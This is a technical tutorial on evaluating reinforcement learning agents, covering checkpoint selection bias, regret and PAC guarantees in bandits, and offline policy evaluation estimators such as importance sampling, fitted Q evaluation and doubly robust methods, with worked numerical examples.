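*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* started with 181 candidate checkpoints. Testing all of them on 100 scenarios for each of four tasks would have taken 72,400 episodes, so the researchers screened them on fewer scenarios, which cut the total to 7,980. They then tested six finalists on the full set and reported the winner's score from that same round. If all six had a true success rate of 0.6 and independent errors, picking the highest average over 400 episodes would inflate the reported score by about 2.5 to 3 points. That is far less than 18 points, but as large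 as many published improvements.

Another way to reduce live testing is to rank the checkpoints without running them. *RACE* (2026) compares the actions each checkpoint would choose with those in recorded successful trajectories. This can reduce the number of candidates before testing on a real robot, where usually only a few trials are possible. But the comparison cannot show whether a policy would recover from its own mistakes, and it yields a ranking rather than a success rate, so the selected policies still need rollouts.

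### Performance as the dataset grows

A learning curve usually shows performance against the agent's steps in the environment. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset without taking any steps. Researchers usually give the algorithm the whole dataset from the start and plot its rollout scores against the amount of computation. This plot doesn't show how much data the algorithm needed.

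*Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies* (Sujit, Braga and colleagues, 2022) proposes Sequential Evaluation to fill this gap. The algorithm starts with a small part of the dataset (5,000 recorded steps in the paper's experiments), then adds one step at a time and updates the policy once for each addition. At regular intervals, the current policy is run in a simulator, and its average return is plotted against the amount of data available so far. The horizontal axis then has much the same meaning as it does for an online agent. The vertical axis still shows the value of a frozen policy, since other policies earned the rewards in the dataset.

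Sujit and colleagues tested seven algorithms on recorded data from three simulated walking robots. Most reached around 90% of their final performance with half of the data. On datasets of about a million steps from a moderately skilled policy, performance leveled off before 300,000 steps. They consider two possible explanations, that the algorithms use data efficiently or that the datasets are too repetitive to be a hard test. Either way, once performance has leveled off, a company is unlikely to gain much from collecting more of the same data.

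The method can also show how an algorithm responds when the quality of the data changes. In one experiment, the first third of the data came from a random policy, the second from a moderately skilled one and the last from an expert. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, the CQL algorithm finished with scores of 93 and 110 on two robots but scored below 1 on the third robot.

These curves depend on how the data arrive as well as on how much there is. Another algorithm, AWAC, scored below 2 on one of the moderate-quality datasets when the data arrived gradually. When Sujit and colleagues supplied each dataset all at once, AWAC's results were similar to those its developers had published. An algorithm's score at the halfway point may therefore differ from the score it would get if trained from scratch on half the data. Training separately on datasets of several sizes would more directly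 show someone how much data to buy, but it takes more computing.

Sequential Evaluation normally needs a simulator for the rollouts. Sujit and colleagues show that an offline estimate can replace the rollouts when there is no simulator. They use fitted Q evaluation, which learns from logged data to predict a policy's return, and plot the predicted value from the starting states. The curve then reflects the errors of the offline estimate as well as those of the learning algorithm.

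## Can one agent do well by both measures?

An agent can usually do well by both measures, although over very long runs no agent can be the best by both. Comparing only agents U and G exaggerates the conflict, because G explores far too little. Suppose a third agent, M, tries each action 50 times and then commits to whichever did better, which is the wrong action with probability 0.022. Over 1,000 rounds, M collects a total reward of about 586, compared with 562 for G, and its final policy is worth about 0.596 per round, compared with 0.563 for G's. U's final policy is slightly better than M's, but U collects 86 less reward in total.

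### From cumulative regret to simple regret

**Simple regret**, the gap in value between the best policy and the one the agent recommends, has a short formula in a bandit. After n rounds, it is

rₙ = μ* − μ(recommended action)

The three agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Trials of each action before committing | Cumulative regret over 1,000 rounds | Expected simple regret at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
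| G | 10 | 38 | 0.037 |
| M | 50 | 14 | 0.004 |
| U | 500 | 100 | practically 0 |

Low cumulative regret guarantees fairly low simple regret. Bubeck and colleagues show this with a rule under which the agent recommends each action with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it played that action. The expected simple regret is then

E[rₙ] = Σᵢ Δᵢ × E[Tᵢ(n)] / n = Rₙ / n

because the cumulative regret Rₙ is the same sum without the division by n. For G, the rule gives 0.038, about the same as before. For U it gives 0.1, since U played both actions equally often and the rule takes no account of which did better. It is handy for proofs, but in practice the agent should normally recommend the action with the best average.

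In episodic tasks, the equivalent is to randomly pick one of the K policies the agent ran. If cumulative regret is of order √K, expected simple regret is then of order 1/√K. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) note in *Beyond No Regret* that this matches the best rate any algorithm can guarantee across all tasks. The measures conflict when we ask how fast an algorithm can learn on one particular task.

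### Why very low regret limits the final policy

On a given bandit, Bubeck and colleagues prove that the smaller the cumulative regret an algorithm guarantees, the larger its simple regret has to be. Suppose that an algorithm's cumulative regret is at most a constant times f(n) on every bandit with success-or-failure rewards. Take any three or more success probabilities, all different and none equal to 1. Then there is some way of assigning them to the actions for which

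E[rₙ] ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D × f(n))

where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant that depends on the bandit. (The theorem has to allow for reassignment because an agent that always recommends the first action has zero regret whenever that action happens to be the best.)

The proof relies on the fact that the best action always has some chance of having failed every time the agent tried it. With a success probability of 0.6, ten failures in a row have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and 500 in a row have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁹. An agent with low cumulative regret has to give up quickly on an action that keeps failing, so a short unlucky streak is enough to mislead it. If the worst action has also failed every time, the agent cannot tell the two apart. Whatever it recommends, it will miss the best action at least half the time, averaged over the two possible assignments of best and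 worst to these actions.

For a good algorithm such as UCB, f(n) is ln n. The lower bound is then proportional to n^(−D), so simple regret can fall only polynomially. Uniform exploration, which tries all the actions equally often, has cumulative regret proportional to n, and its simple regret falls exponentially. With K actions, it is at most about

Σᵢ Δᵢ × e^(−Δᵢ² × n/K)

With two actions and a gap of 0.2, this bound falls to a tenth of its value with every 115 additional rounds. For UCB with a bonus of √(α ln t / Tᵢ), Bubeck and colleagues prove a bound that eventually falls as n^(−2(α−1)). With α = 2, cutting that bound to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as many rounds in total. A larger α makes UCB explore more, which improves this bound but worsens the bound on cumulative regret.

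The theorem describes very long runs, and Bubeck and colleagues stress that UCB can have the lower simple regret in runs of moderate length. Suppose one of 20 actions succeeds with probability 0.6, another with probability 0.5 and the other 18 with probability 0.1. In 1,000 rounds, uniform exploration tries each action 50 times, which leaves about a 16% chance that the second-best action looks better than the best. An agent that drops the 18 poor actions after 20 trials each can try the top two 320 times each, which reduces that chance to about 0.5%. It also collects more reward during the run, so in this example the same behavior improves both measures.

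Bubeck and colleagues ran two simulations with 20 actions, each averaged over 10,000 repetitions. In one, uniform exploration was competitive with UCB for roughly the first 80 rounds. Over a moderate number of rounds, UCB had lower simple regret in both, and the plots end before uniform exploration overtakes it. By the time it does, simple regret is usually so small that the difference matters little in practice.

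### Counting bad episodes

Another way to judge a learning algorithm is to count how often it performs badly. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines N(ε) as the number of episodes, over an unlimited run, in which the value of the agent's policy is more than ε below that of the best policy. An algorithm has a **PAC guarantee** ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) stays below a bound known in advance. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) uses another common definition, which limits simple regret by requiring the algorithm to output a policy within ε of the best after a specified number of episodes.

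The count treats a shortfall just over the threshold the same as a disastrous one, and it ignores any shortfall below the threshold. With ε = 0.1, an agent can satisfy the guarantee and still fall 0.09 short of optimal in every episode, so its regret grows linearly. Conversely, an agent can have logarithmic regret and still make infinitely many mistakes, as in Leike's example.

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound for small ε on all two-armed bandits. Consider two bandits, A and B. The first action succeeds with probability 0.55 in both, and the second succeeds with probability 0.50 in A and 0.60 in B. To satisfy a PAC bound with ε below 0.05, an agent in A must eventually stop trying the second action. Suppose it stops after 50 trials. Each trial's result is at most 1.25 times as likely in A as in B, so the full set of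 50 results is at most 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000, times as likely. An agent in B therefore has at least about a 1 in 70,000 chance of seeing the same results and abandoning the better action. It then loses 0.05 per round forever, so its expected regret grows linearly. To prevent this, the agent must keep trying the second action forever, which in A means making infinitely many mistakes and violating the PAC bound.

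The growth can be very slow. In this example, the argument guarantees an average loss of only about one success per 1.4 million rounds. An agent that gives up sooner may lose far more, but the theorem alone gives little reason to expect a noticeable loss in a run of ordinary length.

A PAC bound for a single ε also converts poorly into a regret bound. Suppose that an agent may have 1/ε² bad episodes, each losing at most 1, and may lose ε in every other episode. Its regret over T episodes can reach about 1/ε² + εT. The two terms balance when ε = T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million episodes with ε = 0.01, the bound is about 20,000, whereas √T is 1,000. Dann and colleagues prove that T^(2/3) is the best rate such a conversion can give, and that it holds only for a run whose length matches ε. In a longer run, the εT term dominates and the bound grows linearly with T.

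### A guarantee at every level of accuracy

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, **Uniform-PAC**, which limits N(ε) for every ε > 0 at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent can have only a limited number of shortfalls above any given size, though the limit is looser for smaller sizes. Its policies therefore converge to the best one, and it satisfies the ordinary PAC guarantee for every ε.

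It also has low regret with high probability, because adding up the shortfalls of all episodes gives the same total as adding up, over all levels ε, the number of episodes whose shortfall exceeds ε. If N(ε) is at most 1/ε² and no episode loses more than 1, regret over T episodes is at most

∫₀¹ min(T, 1/ε²) dε = 2√T − 1

or 1,999 over a million episodes, a tenth of the figure for a single ε.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the theorem concerns expected regret. Uniform-PAC allows the algorithm to fail with probability δ, and a failure can last forever. If δ is 1% and a failed run loses 0.2 per episode, failures add 0.002 per episode to expected regret, or 2,000 over a million episodes. Expected regret includes these failed runs, which a bound that holds with 99% probability leaves out. Steier writes that Uniform-PAC showed PAC and regret to be two views of the same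 statistical challenge, which is true of high-probability regret but not of expected regret over an unlimited run. If the length T is known in advance, the designer can set δ to 1/T, and failures then add at most one episode's worth of loss to the expected total. The smaller δ loosens the bounds only slightly, since they grow with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Standard UCB is not Uniform-PAC. Its bonus for an action keeps growing with ln t while the action goes untried, so it returns to every poor action infinitely often. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses a bonus that shrinks roughly as √(ln ln n / n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, so the bonus does not grow between tries. UBEV was the first algorithm with a Uniform-PAC guarantee, and its regret grows as √T, the best possible rate in the number of episodes.

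Uniform-PAC limits the number of bad episodes but not when they happen. An agent allowed 100 episodes with a shortfall above 0.1 could have one of them after a billion good episodes. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unacceptable in a clinical trial, where patients should receive better treatment as evidence accumulates. Under their guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in every round t stays below a limit that eventually shrinks with t, at best in proportion to 1/√t.

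Algorithms that permanently eliminate an action once the evidence against it is strong enough can achieve this rate. Optimistic algorithms cannot, because they may return to a poor action late in the run, after the better action's bonus has shrunk. But an algorithm that eliminates the best action by mistake never recovers. Liu and colleagues confirm that their guarantee implies Uniform-PAC and so, by the impossibility theorem, rules out sublinear expected regret over an unlimited run.

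### When the best action teaches little

In tasks with several states, an agent may have to act badly to reach the states it needs to learn about. In a simple example from Wagenmaker and colleagues, the better action in the starting state leads to state 2 with a small probability p and otherwise to state 1, while the worse action always leads to state 2. To find the best policy, the agent also has to learn which action is best in state 2, where the gap is Δ₂.

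An agent with low regret mostly takes the better first action, so it needs on the order of 1/(pΔ₂²) episodes to learn about state 2. An agent that deliberately takes the worse first action needs only on the order of 1/Δ₂². If p is 0.01 and Δ₂ is 0.1, the first agent needs 10,000 episodes and the second needs 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. MOCA, an algorithm by Wagenmaker and colleagues, deliberately explores this way and collects less reward while doing so.

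How much the extra knowledge helps depends on where the policy will be used. If deployment conditions match training, choosing wrongly in state 2 loses 0.1 reward in one episode out of 100, or 0.001 per episode on average. If state 2 is an emergency that occurs more often in deployment than in training, the average loss could be much larger. The advantage can also be large when a nearly optimal policy is good enough. In a second family of tasks, the number of episodes that low-regret algorithms need grows as 1/ε for small ε, while the number MOCA needs does not grow. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a further warning against converting between the measures, with a task where converting a task-specific regret bound implies faster learning than any algorithm can achieve.

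The conflict largely disappears if the goal is variety rather than the single best action. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration*, study agents that should choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is its mean reward. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and β = 1, the agent should take the first action 55% of the time and the second 45%. An agent close to this target keeps collecting data on both actions without deliberately exploring. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh measure regret by the distance from the target distribution and prove that a nearly greedy algorithm is close to optimal for both simple and cumulative regret. As β increases, the target concentrates on the best action and the problem becomes an ordinary bandit problem.

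### How long will the policy be used?

If an agent learns for n rounds and its recommended policy then runs unchanged for m more, the total regret is

Rₙ + m × rₙ

Cumulative regret dominates the total when m is small, and simple regret dominates when m is large. The 1,650 further rounds that U needs to catch up with G are U's extra regret during learning, about 61.5, divided by G's simple regret of 0.0372. Adding M to the comparison gives these totals:

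| Further rounds | Total regret of U | Total regret of G | Total regret of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 38 | 14 |
| 1,650 | 100 | 100 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 411 | 58 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3,760 | 453 |

Which measure matters depends on the length of deployment. G is the better of the two for 1,000 further rounds and a very poor choice for 100,000. U needs about 19,600 further rounds to overtake M, which explored enough to make mistakes rare. If losses during learning count double, the break-even points double too. The calculation assumes that the policy stays frozen; an agent that kept learning could correct an early mistake.

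Experimenters can also use the data to decide when to stop learning. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, study a population of fixed size in which the experimenter tests treatments on one person after another, then gives everyone else the treatment that looks best. They count regret over both phases and ask how long the experiment has to last. Standard low-regret algorithms take a long time to reach a decision. Thompson sampling, for example, picks each treatment with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far, so once one treatment looks clearly best, the algorithm learns little about the others.

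A variant called top-two Thompson sampling picks the favorite with probability β and otherwise picks a plausible alternative. Qin and Russo prove that, for very large populations, a suitable algorithm can keep the experiment within 1/(1 − β) times the shortest possible length and total regret within 1/β times the minimum. With β = 0.5, both are at most twice their minimums. Raising β to 0.9 limits regret to at most 11% above the minimum, but the experiment may take up to ten times the shortest length. Getting arbitrarily close to the minimum regret makes the experiment disproportionately long.

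These results concern choosing the right treatment. Measuring precisely how good every treatment is takes more exploration and may raise regret further, as *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) notes. Qin and Russo caution that their theory does not suit small populations, costly experiments or treatments that are nearly equal. In those cases, deploying a treatment quickly, even an inferior one, may be better than running the experiment needed to find the best.

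## How can a policy be valued from data that another policy collected?

Offline policy evaluation (OPE) estimates J(π), the value of a target policy π, from n trajectories that a logging policy b collected. Averaging the logged returns would estimate the value of b instead, because the log contains trajectories in the proportions that b produces, which differ from those that π would produce.

A two-step task is enough to compare the methods. At each step the agent picks action A, which gives a reward of 1, or action B, which gives a reward of 0. The logging policy picks each with probability 0.5, so its value is 1. The target policy picks A with probability 0.9, so its value is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. An analyst who does not know the target policy's value has a log of three trajectories, AA, AB and BA, with returns of 2, 1 and 1.

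*More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) sorts the methods into three groups. Importance sampling reweights the logged returns, the direct method fits a model, and doubly robust estimation combines the two.

### What the log has to provide

**Coverage** means that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, so b(a|s) > 0 wherever π(a|s) > 0. A log in which the agent always picked B contains no information about A. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that this condition typically rules out deterministic logging policies. Some operators therefore add a little randomness. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe this practice in one-step problems such as choosing which content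 to show a visitor. Coverage is only a minimum requirement, since an action with a logging probability of 0.1% satisfies it but appears only about ten times in 10,000 decisions.

Methods that use importance weights require **logging probabilities** that are known or can be estimated. A website that randomizes its choices can store the probabilities along with the actions. A hospital has to estimate them from how often its doctors gave each treatment to similar patients. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that statisticians call this probability the propensity score. Errors matter most when the probability is small, because the weights divide by it. Mistaking 0.02 for 0.01 doubles the weight. Uehara and colleagues describe a common safeguard, which is to raise any estimated probability below a threshold to that threshold. This limits the largest weights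 but introduces some bias.

**No hidden causes** means that nothing outside the records influenced both the action and the reward. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill, but the records don't show which. A drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. The doctors can see how ill each patient is, and they give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. In the log, 58% of treated patients and 72% of untreated patients recover. OPE would therefore value treating everyone at 58% and treating nobody at 72%, while the true values are 70% and 60%. More data of the same kind would not correct this error. The problem could not arise if the logging policy chose actions at random, with probabilities that depended only on recorded information.

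**An unchanged environment** means that actions still have the effects they had when the log was made. A pricing policy evaluated on last year's sales may fail if a competitor has opened since. A related assumption, called consistency in statistics, is that the recorded action would produce the recorded outcome under any policy. Vaccination can violate it because one person's vaccination also protects others, so a policy that vaccinates everyone changes the outcome even for people whose treatment stays the same.

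### Importance sampling

Dividing a trajectory's probability under π by its probability under b gives

P_π(τ) / P_b(τ) = [p(s₀) π(a₀|s₀) p(r₀, s₁|s₀, a₀) π(a₁|s₁) …] / [p(s₀) b(a₀|s₀) p(r₀, s₁|s₀, a₀) b(a₁|s₁) …]

Every environment factor (marked p) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving

w(τ) = π(a₀|s₀)/b(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × …

This ratio is the importance weight. The analyst can compute it without knowing anything about how the environment works. To see why it helps, write the value as a sum over all possible trajectories, where G(τ) is the return:

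J(π) = Σ P_π(τ) G(τ) = Σ P_b(τ) w(τ) G(τ)

The last expression is the average of w × G under the logging policy, and the log is a sample from that policy. **Ordinary importance sampling** therefore estimates J(π) by

(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

In the example, each A contributes a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each B a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. AA has a weight of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, and AB and BA each have a weight of 0.36. The estimate is

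(3.24 × 2 + 0.36 × 1 + 0.36 × 1) / 3 = 2.4

No policy can earn more than 2 in this task, so the policy's true value cannot be 2.4. The method is still unbiased, because its estimates would average 1.8 over many logs of the same size. This estimate is too high because AA, which has by far the largest weight, makes up a third of this log but only a quarter of the trajectories expected under the logging policy. If the next trajectory is BB, with a return of 0, the estimate falls to 7.2/4 = 1.8.

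The variance of the estimate is

(E[w²G²] − J(π)²) / n

where the expectation is over trajectories from the logging policy. In the example it is 7.32/n. Rollouts of the target policy would have a variance of only 0.18/n, so ordinary importance sampling needs about 41 times as many trajectories for the same precision.

But the method does not require the Markov property, because its weights depend only on the action probabilities. Jiang and Xie note that it applies directly to tasks where the agent sees only part of the state.

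### Smaller and steadier weights

The second action in an episode cannot affect the first reward. Ordinary importance sampling nevertheless multiplies the first reward by the ratio for the second action, which adds noise. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, introduced **per-decision importance sampling**, which weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

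average over the log of [w₀r₀ + γw₁r₁ + γ²w₂r₂ + …]

Here wₜ is the product of the ratios from the start of the episode through step t. In trajectory AB, the reward from A now has a weight of 1.8 instead of 0.36. The estimate remains unbiased because the omitted ratios average 1 regardless of what happened earlier. Its variance in the example is 3.95/n, slightly more than half that of ordinary importance sampling.

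The three logged trajectories again give 2.4. The two methods agree here because the sample happens to contain every possible trajectory once except BB. Both methods assign BB a contribution of 0, so the other three contributions must add up to 4 × 1.8 = 7.2, and their average is 7.2 / 3 = 2.4.

**Weighted importance sampling** divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

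(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The weights should average 1, but in this log they average 3.96/3 = 1.32, which suggests that the log over-represents trajectories that the target policy favors. Dividing the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights corrects for this and gives 7.2/3.96, or about 1.82. As Precup and colleagues explain, a trajectory with a huge weight now increases the denominator as well as the numerator, which makes the estimate more stable. The result is a weighted average of the logged returns, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

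This method introduces some bias. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is the logged return, which averages 1, the value of the logging policy. With two trajectories, the estimates average about 1.32. The method is consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as the log grows, so the estimates approach the target policy's value of 1.8. With 100 trajectories, the bias is only about 0.005 and the variance is about 0.15/n, a fiftieth of the variance of ordinary importance sampling.

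The two improvements can be combined. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) divides the weights at each step by their average at that step, and describes this version as the most practical importance sampling method for producing a single estimate. In the example, the combined method gives about 1.86.

### Learning a model from the log

The **direct method** avoids importance weights. It often estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. The value of the policy is then the average, over the logged starting states, of

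V(s₀) = Σₐ π(a|s₀) Q(s₀, a)

An analyst can obtain Q by estimating the environment's rewards and transition probabilities and then computing what the policy would earn. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) skips that step and learns Q directly. Jiang and Xie present it as a sequence of ordinary regressions:

1. Split the logged trajectories into single steps (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state.
2. Start with any guess for Q, such as 0 everywhere.
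3. For each step, compute the label r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′), using the current Q. At the end of an episode the label is just r.
4. Fit a new Q that predicts these labels from s and a.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until Q settles, then average V over the starting states.

In the example, suppose FQE keeps a separate value for each action at each step. After one round, the value is 1 for A and 0 for B at both steps. In the next round, the labels for the first step also include the predicted value of the second, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The first-step values become 1.9 for A and 0.9 for B, and the estimate is 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. FQE finds the exact answer from three trajectories because the rewards are not random and the log contains both actions at both steps.

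Real tasks have too many states to estimate a separate value for each, so the analyst has to use a model that generalizes across states, and that model may be wrong. Suppose the analyst instead uses a model fitted to older records, which assigns a value of 0.8 to A and 0 to B. The direct method then gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. This estimate is off by 0.36, and collecting more trajectories won't reduce the error unless the model changes.

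A wrong model can be the better choice when data are scarce. Statisticians usually judge estimates by their mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. This model's is 0.36², or about 0.13. Per-decision importance sampling has a mean squared error of 3.95/n, which is larger than the model's until the log contains 31 trajectories.

In practice nobody knows the bias, and Farajtabar and colleagues stress that it is hard to measure from the log. They add that a model fitted without regard to the target policy may be accurate mainly in situations that policy never encounters. For example, a model of a hospital's patients could predict outcomes well for the usual treatment but badly for a rare one that the new policy relies on.

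FQE can also diverge with unlimited data, even when the model can represent the true Q exactly, according to a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that Jiang and Xie cite. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so the true values are 0. The model has one adjustable number, v, and predicts v for state 1 and 2v for state 2, so v = 0 is exactly right. If FQE starts at v = 1 with γ = 0.99, the label for both states is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. When both states are equally common in the data, the best fit to these labels is v = 1.188. Each further round multiplies v by 1.188, and after 20 rounds it is above 31.

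The labels in this example are equal for both states, which the model can represent only if both are 0. The Bellman completeness condition excludes such cases by requiring that, for every Q the model can represent, it can also represent the labels computed from that Q. Jiang and Xie warn that a more flexible model may violate this condition more badly, because it must represent the labels computed from more functions. This differs from most of machine learning, where a more flexible model can come closer to the truth.

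When the condition holds, value-based methods need a weaker form of coverage than importance sampling does. The log has to contain the state-action pairs that the target policy would encounter, but not whole trajectories like those it would produce. For Bellman residual minimization, a close relative of FQE, Jiang and Xie derive an error proportional to √(C/n), where n is now the number of logged steps and C is the largest ratio of how often the target policy encounters a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. In the two-step example, C is 1.8, while the largest weight of a whole trajectory is 3.24.

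### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts with the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. Statisticians developed the idea, others adapted it to bandits, and Jiang and Li extended it to tasks with several steps. In a form that Thomas and Brunskill derived, the estimate is

average over the log of [V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗwₜ × (rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))]

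The hats mark the model's predictions. The term in parentheses is the prediction error at step t, the difference between the model's prediction before the step and its prediction afterwards, including the reward just received. If the model is exactly right, these errors average 0.

The model that values A at 0.8 is wrong by 0.2 when the agent picks A and correct when it picks B. For trajectory AA, the estimate is 1.44 + 1.8 × 0.2 + 3.24 × 0.2 = 2.448. AB gives 1.44 + 1.8 × 0.2 = 1.8, and BA gives 1.44 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 1.512. The average is 1.92, closer to the truth than 1.44 or 2.4. Adding BB, which contributes 1.44 because the model makes no errors on it, brings the average to 1.8.

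The correction here equals 0.2 times the per-decision estimate of 2.4. Its variance is therefore 0.2², or 4%, of the per-decision variance, about 0.16/n. The estimate is unbiased even though the model is wrong, because the logging probabilities are known. The method gets its name because, when the analyst has to estimate these probabilities too, it is consistent if either the probabilities or the model is right. If the model valued A correctly at 1, every surprise would be 0 and the estimate would be 1.8 whatever weights the analyst used.

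A bad enough model increases the variance. If the model valued A at 3, the surprises would be −2 and the variance four times that of per-decision importance sampling. Kallus and Uehara (2019) note in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that doubly robust estimates can then be worse than both ordinary and weighted importance sampling. They propose estimators that always improve on all three in efficiency and, like weighted importance sampling, stay within fixed bounds. Farajtabar and colleagues choose the model that minimizes the variance of the final doubly robust estimate, which may not be the model with the most accurate predictions overall.

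Even a perfect model leaves some variance if rewards or transitions are random. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased method can avoid this variance when nothing is known about the task's structure and every different history counts as a different state.

The analyst must also use different trajectories to fit the model and to correct it. If the same trajectories do both, the model may have fitted their noise, and its errors on them will look too small. Jiang and Li split the log into parts, use each part to correct a model fitted to the others, and average the results, so that every trajectory contributes to the estimate. The target policy must also be independent of the evaluation data, for the same reason that a checkpoint chosen for its high score needs a second, independent test.

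### Blending the estimates

Thomas and Brunskill accept a small bias in exchange for less variance. Their **weighted doubly robust** estimator divides each weight by the sum of the weights at that step, as in weighted importance sampling. In the example, the estimate is about 1.81.

An analyst could also vary how much of each episode relies on the model, using importance weights for the first few rewards and the model for the rest. In the example, using the model alone gives 1.44, correcting only the first step with importance weights gives about 1.63, and correcting both steps gives 1.81. Each additional corrected step tends to reduce the bias and increase the variance.

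Their MAGIC estimator takes a weighted average of such estimates. It chooses nonnegative shares that add up to 1 and minimize

(estimated bias)² + estimated variance

The variance can be estimated from differences between the logged trajectories. The bias is harder to estimate because it depends on the unknown true value. To estimate it, MAGIC computes a confidence interval around the fully corrected estimate and measures how far each of the other estimates lies outside that interval. With little data, the interval is wide, most of the estimates lie inside it, and the average gives more weight to the low-variance model. As data accumulate, the interval narrows, and a model with a large bias receives less weight.

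This blend is useful when the model is reliable for only part of an episode. Thomas and Brunskill give the example of a tutoring program that at first knows little about what a student understands. The estimator can use importance weights for the uncertain early steps and the model for the later ones.

### Weighting states instead of histories

The methods so far weight a reward by everything the agent did beforehand. In the two-step example, the first action has no effect on the second reward, because the agent is in the same situation either way. The weight for the second reward still includes the first action's ratio, so the reward for choosing A in the second step has a weight of 3.24 if the first action was A and 0.36 if it was B.

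**Marginalized importance sampling** replaces the product of ratios with a single comparison of how often each policy reaches a state and takes an action there:

[d_π(s) × π(a|s)] / [d_b(s) × b(a|s)]

Here d_π(s) and d_b(s) are the probabilities of being in state s at that step under the target and logging policies. The idea goes back to *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, a 2018 paper by Qiang Liu and others on tasks without a fixed end. In the example, both policies are always in the same state, so the state ratio is 1. Each A has a weight of 1.8 at either step, and the variance falls from 3.95/n to 1.62/n. The estimate from the three trajectories is again 2.4, for the same reason as before.

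State ratios help only when different histories lead to the same state. If A led to one room and B to another, the target policy would reach the first room in 90% of episodes and the logging policy in 50%. That room's state ratio would be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, the same as the action ratio for A, so using it instead would not help.

State ratios usually have to be estimated. Uehara and colleagues describe doing this one step at a time. For each state, the analyst multiplies the previous state's ratio by the previous action's ratio and averages the product over all logged visits to that state. Wang's lecture *OPE in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents the approach as suitable for tasks with few states but many actions, where the log is too small to estimate how every action changes the state. If the recorded state omits something that matters, the ratios group together situations that differ,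 and the estimate may be biased. Ordinary importance sampling avoids this risk if the logging probabilities are correct. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) is recent work on estimating state ratios.

Estimating the logging policy's action probabilities can sometimes give a better result than using the true ones. Four of the six logged actions are A, so an analyst who did not know the logging policy would estimate that it picks A with probability 2/3. The ratio for A would then be 0.9/(2/3) = 1.35 instead of 1.8, and marginalized importance sampling would give 4 × 1.35/3 = 1.8, the exact value. The estimated probability corrects for A appearing in this log more often than expected.

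The methods compare as follows on the example. The typical error is the root mean squared error for a log of 100 trajectories.

| Method | Estimate from AA, AB, BA | After adding BB | Typical error, 100 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 2.40 | 1.80 | 0.27 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 2.40 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Marginalized importance sampling | 2.40 | 1.80 | 0.13 |
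| Weighted importance sampling | 1.82 | 1.80 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust, A valued at 0.8 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 0.04 |
| Direct method, A valued at 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, separate values | 1.80 | 1.80 | practically 0 |

For comparison, an estimate from 100 rollouts of the target policy would have a typical error of 0.04. OPE can match this here because the episodes are short, the rewards are not random and the logging policy tries both actions often.

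### The best accuracy any method can achieve

An efficiency bound is the lowest mean squared error that any well-behaved estimator can reach as the log grows. ("Well-behaved" excludes methods whose large-sample behavior changes sharply after a tiny change in the environment.) For a task with a single decision, Uehara and colleagues give the bound as

(1/n) × { E[ρ² × Var(r|s, a)] + Var(V(s)) }

where ρ = π(a|s)/b(a|s), and the averages are over the logged data. The term with ρ² comes from random rewards, and it is large when the target policy often takes actions that are rare in the log. The other term comes from differences between starting states, which would affect rollouts too.

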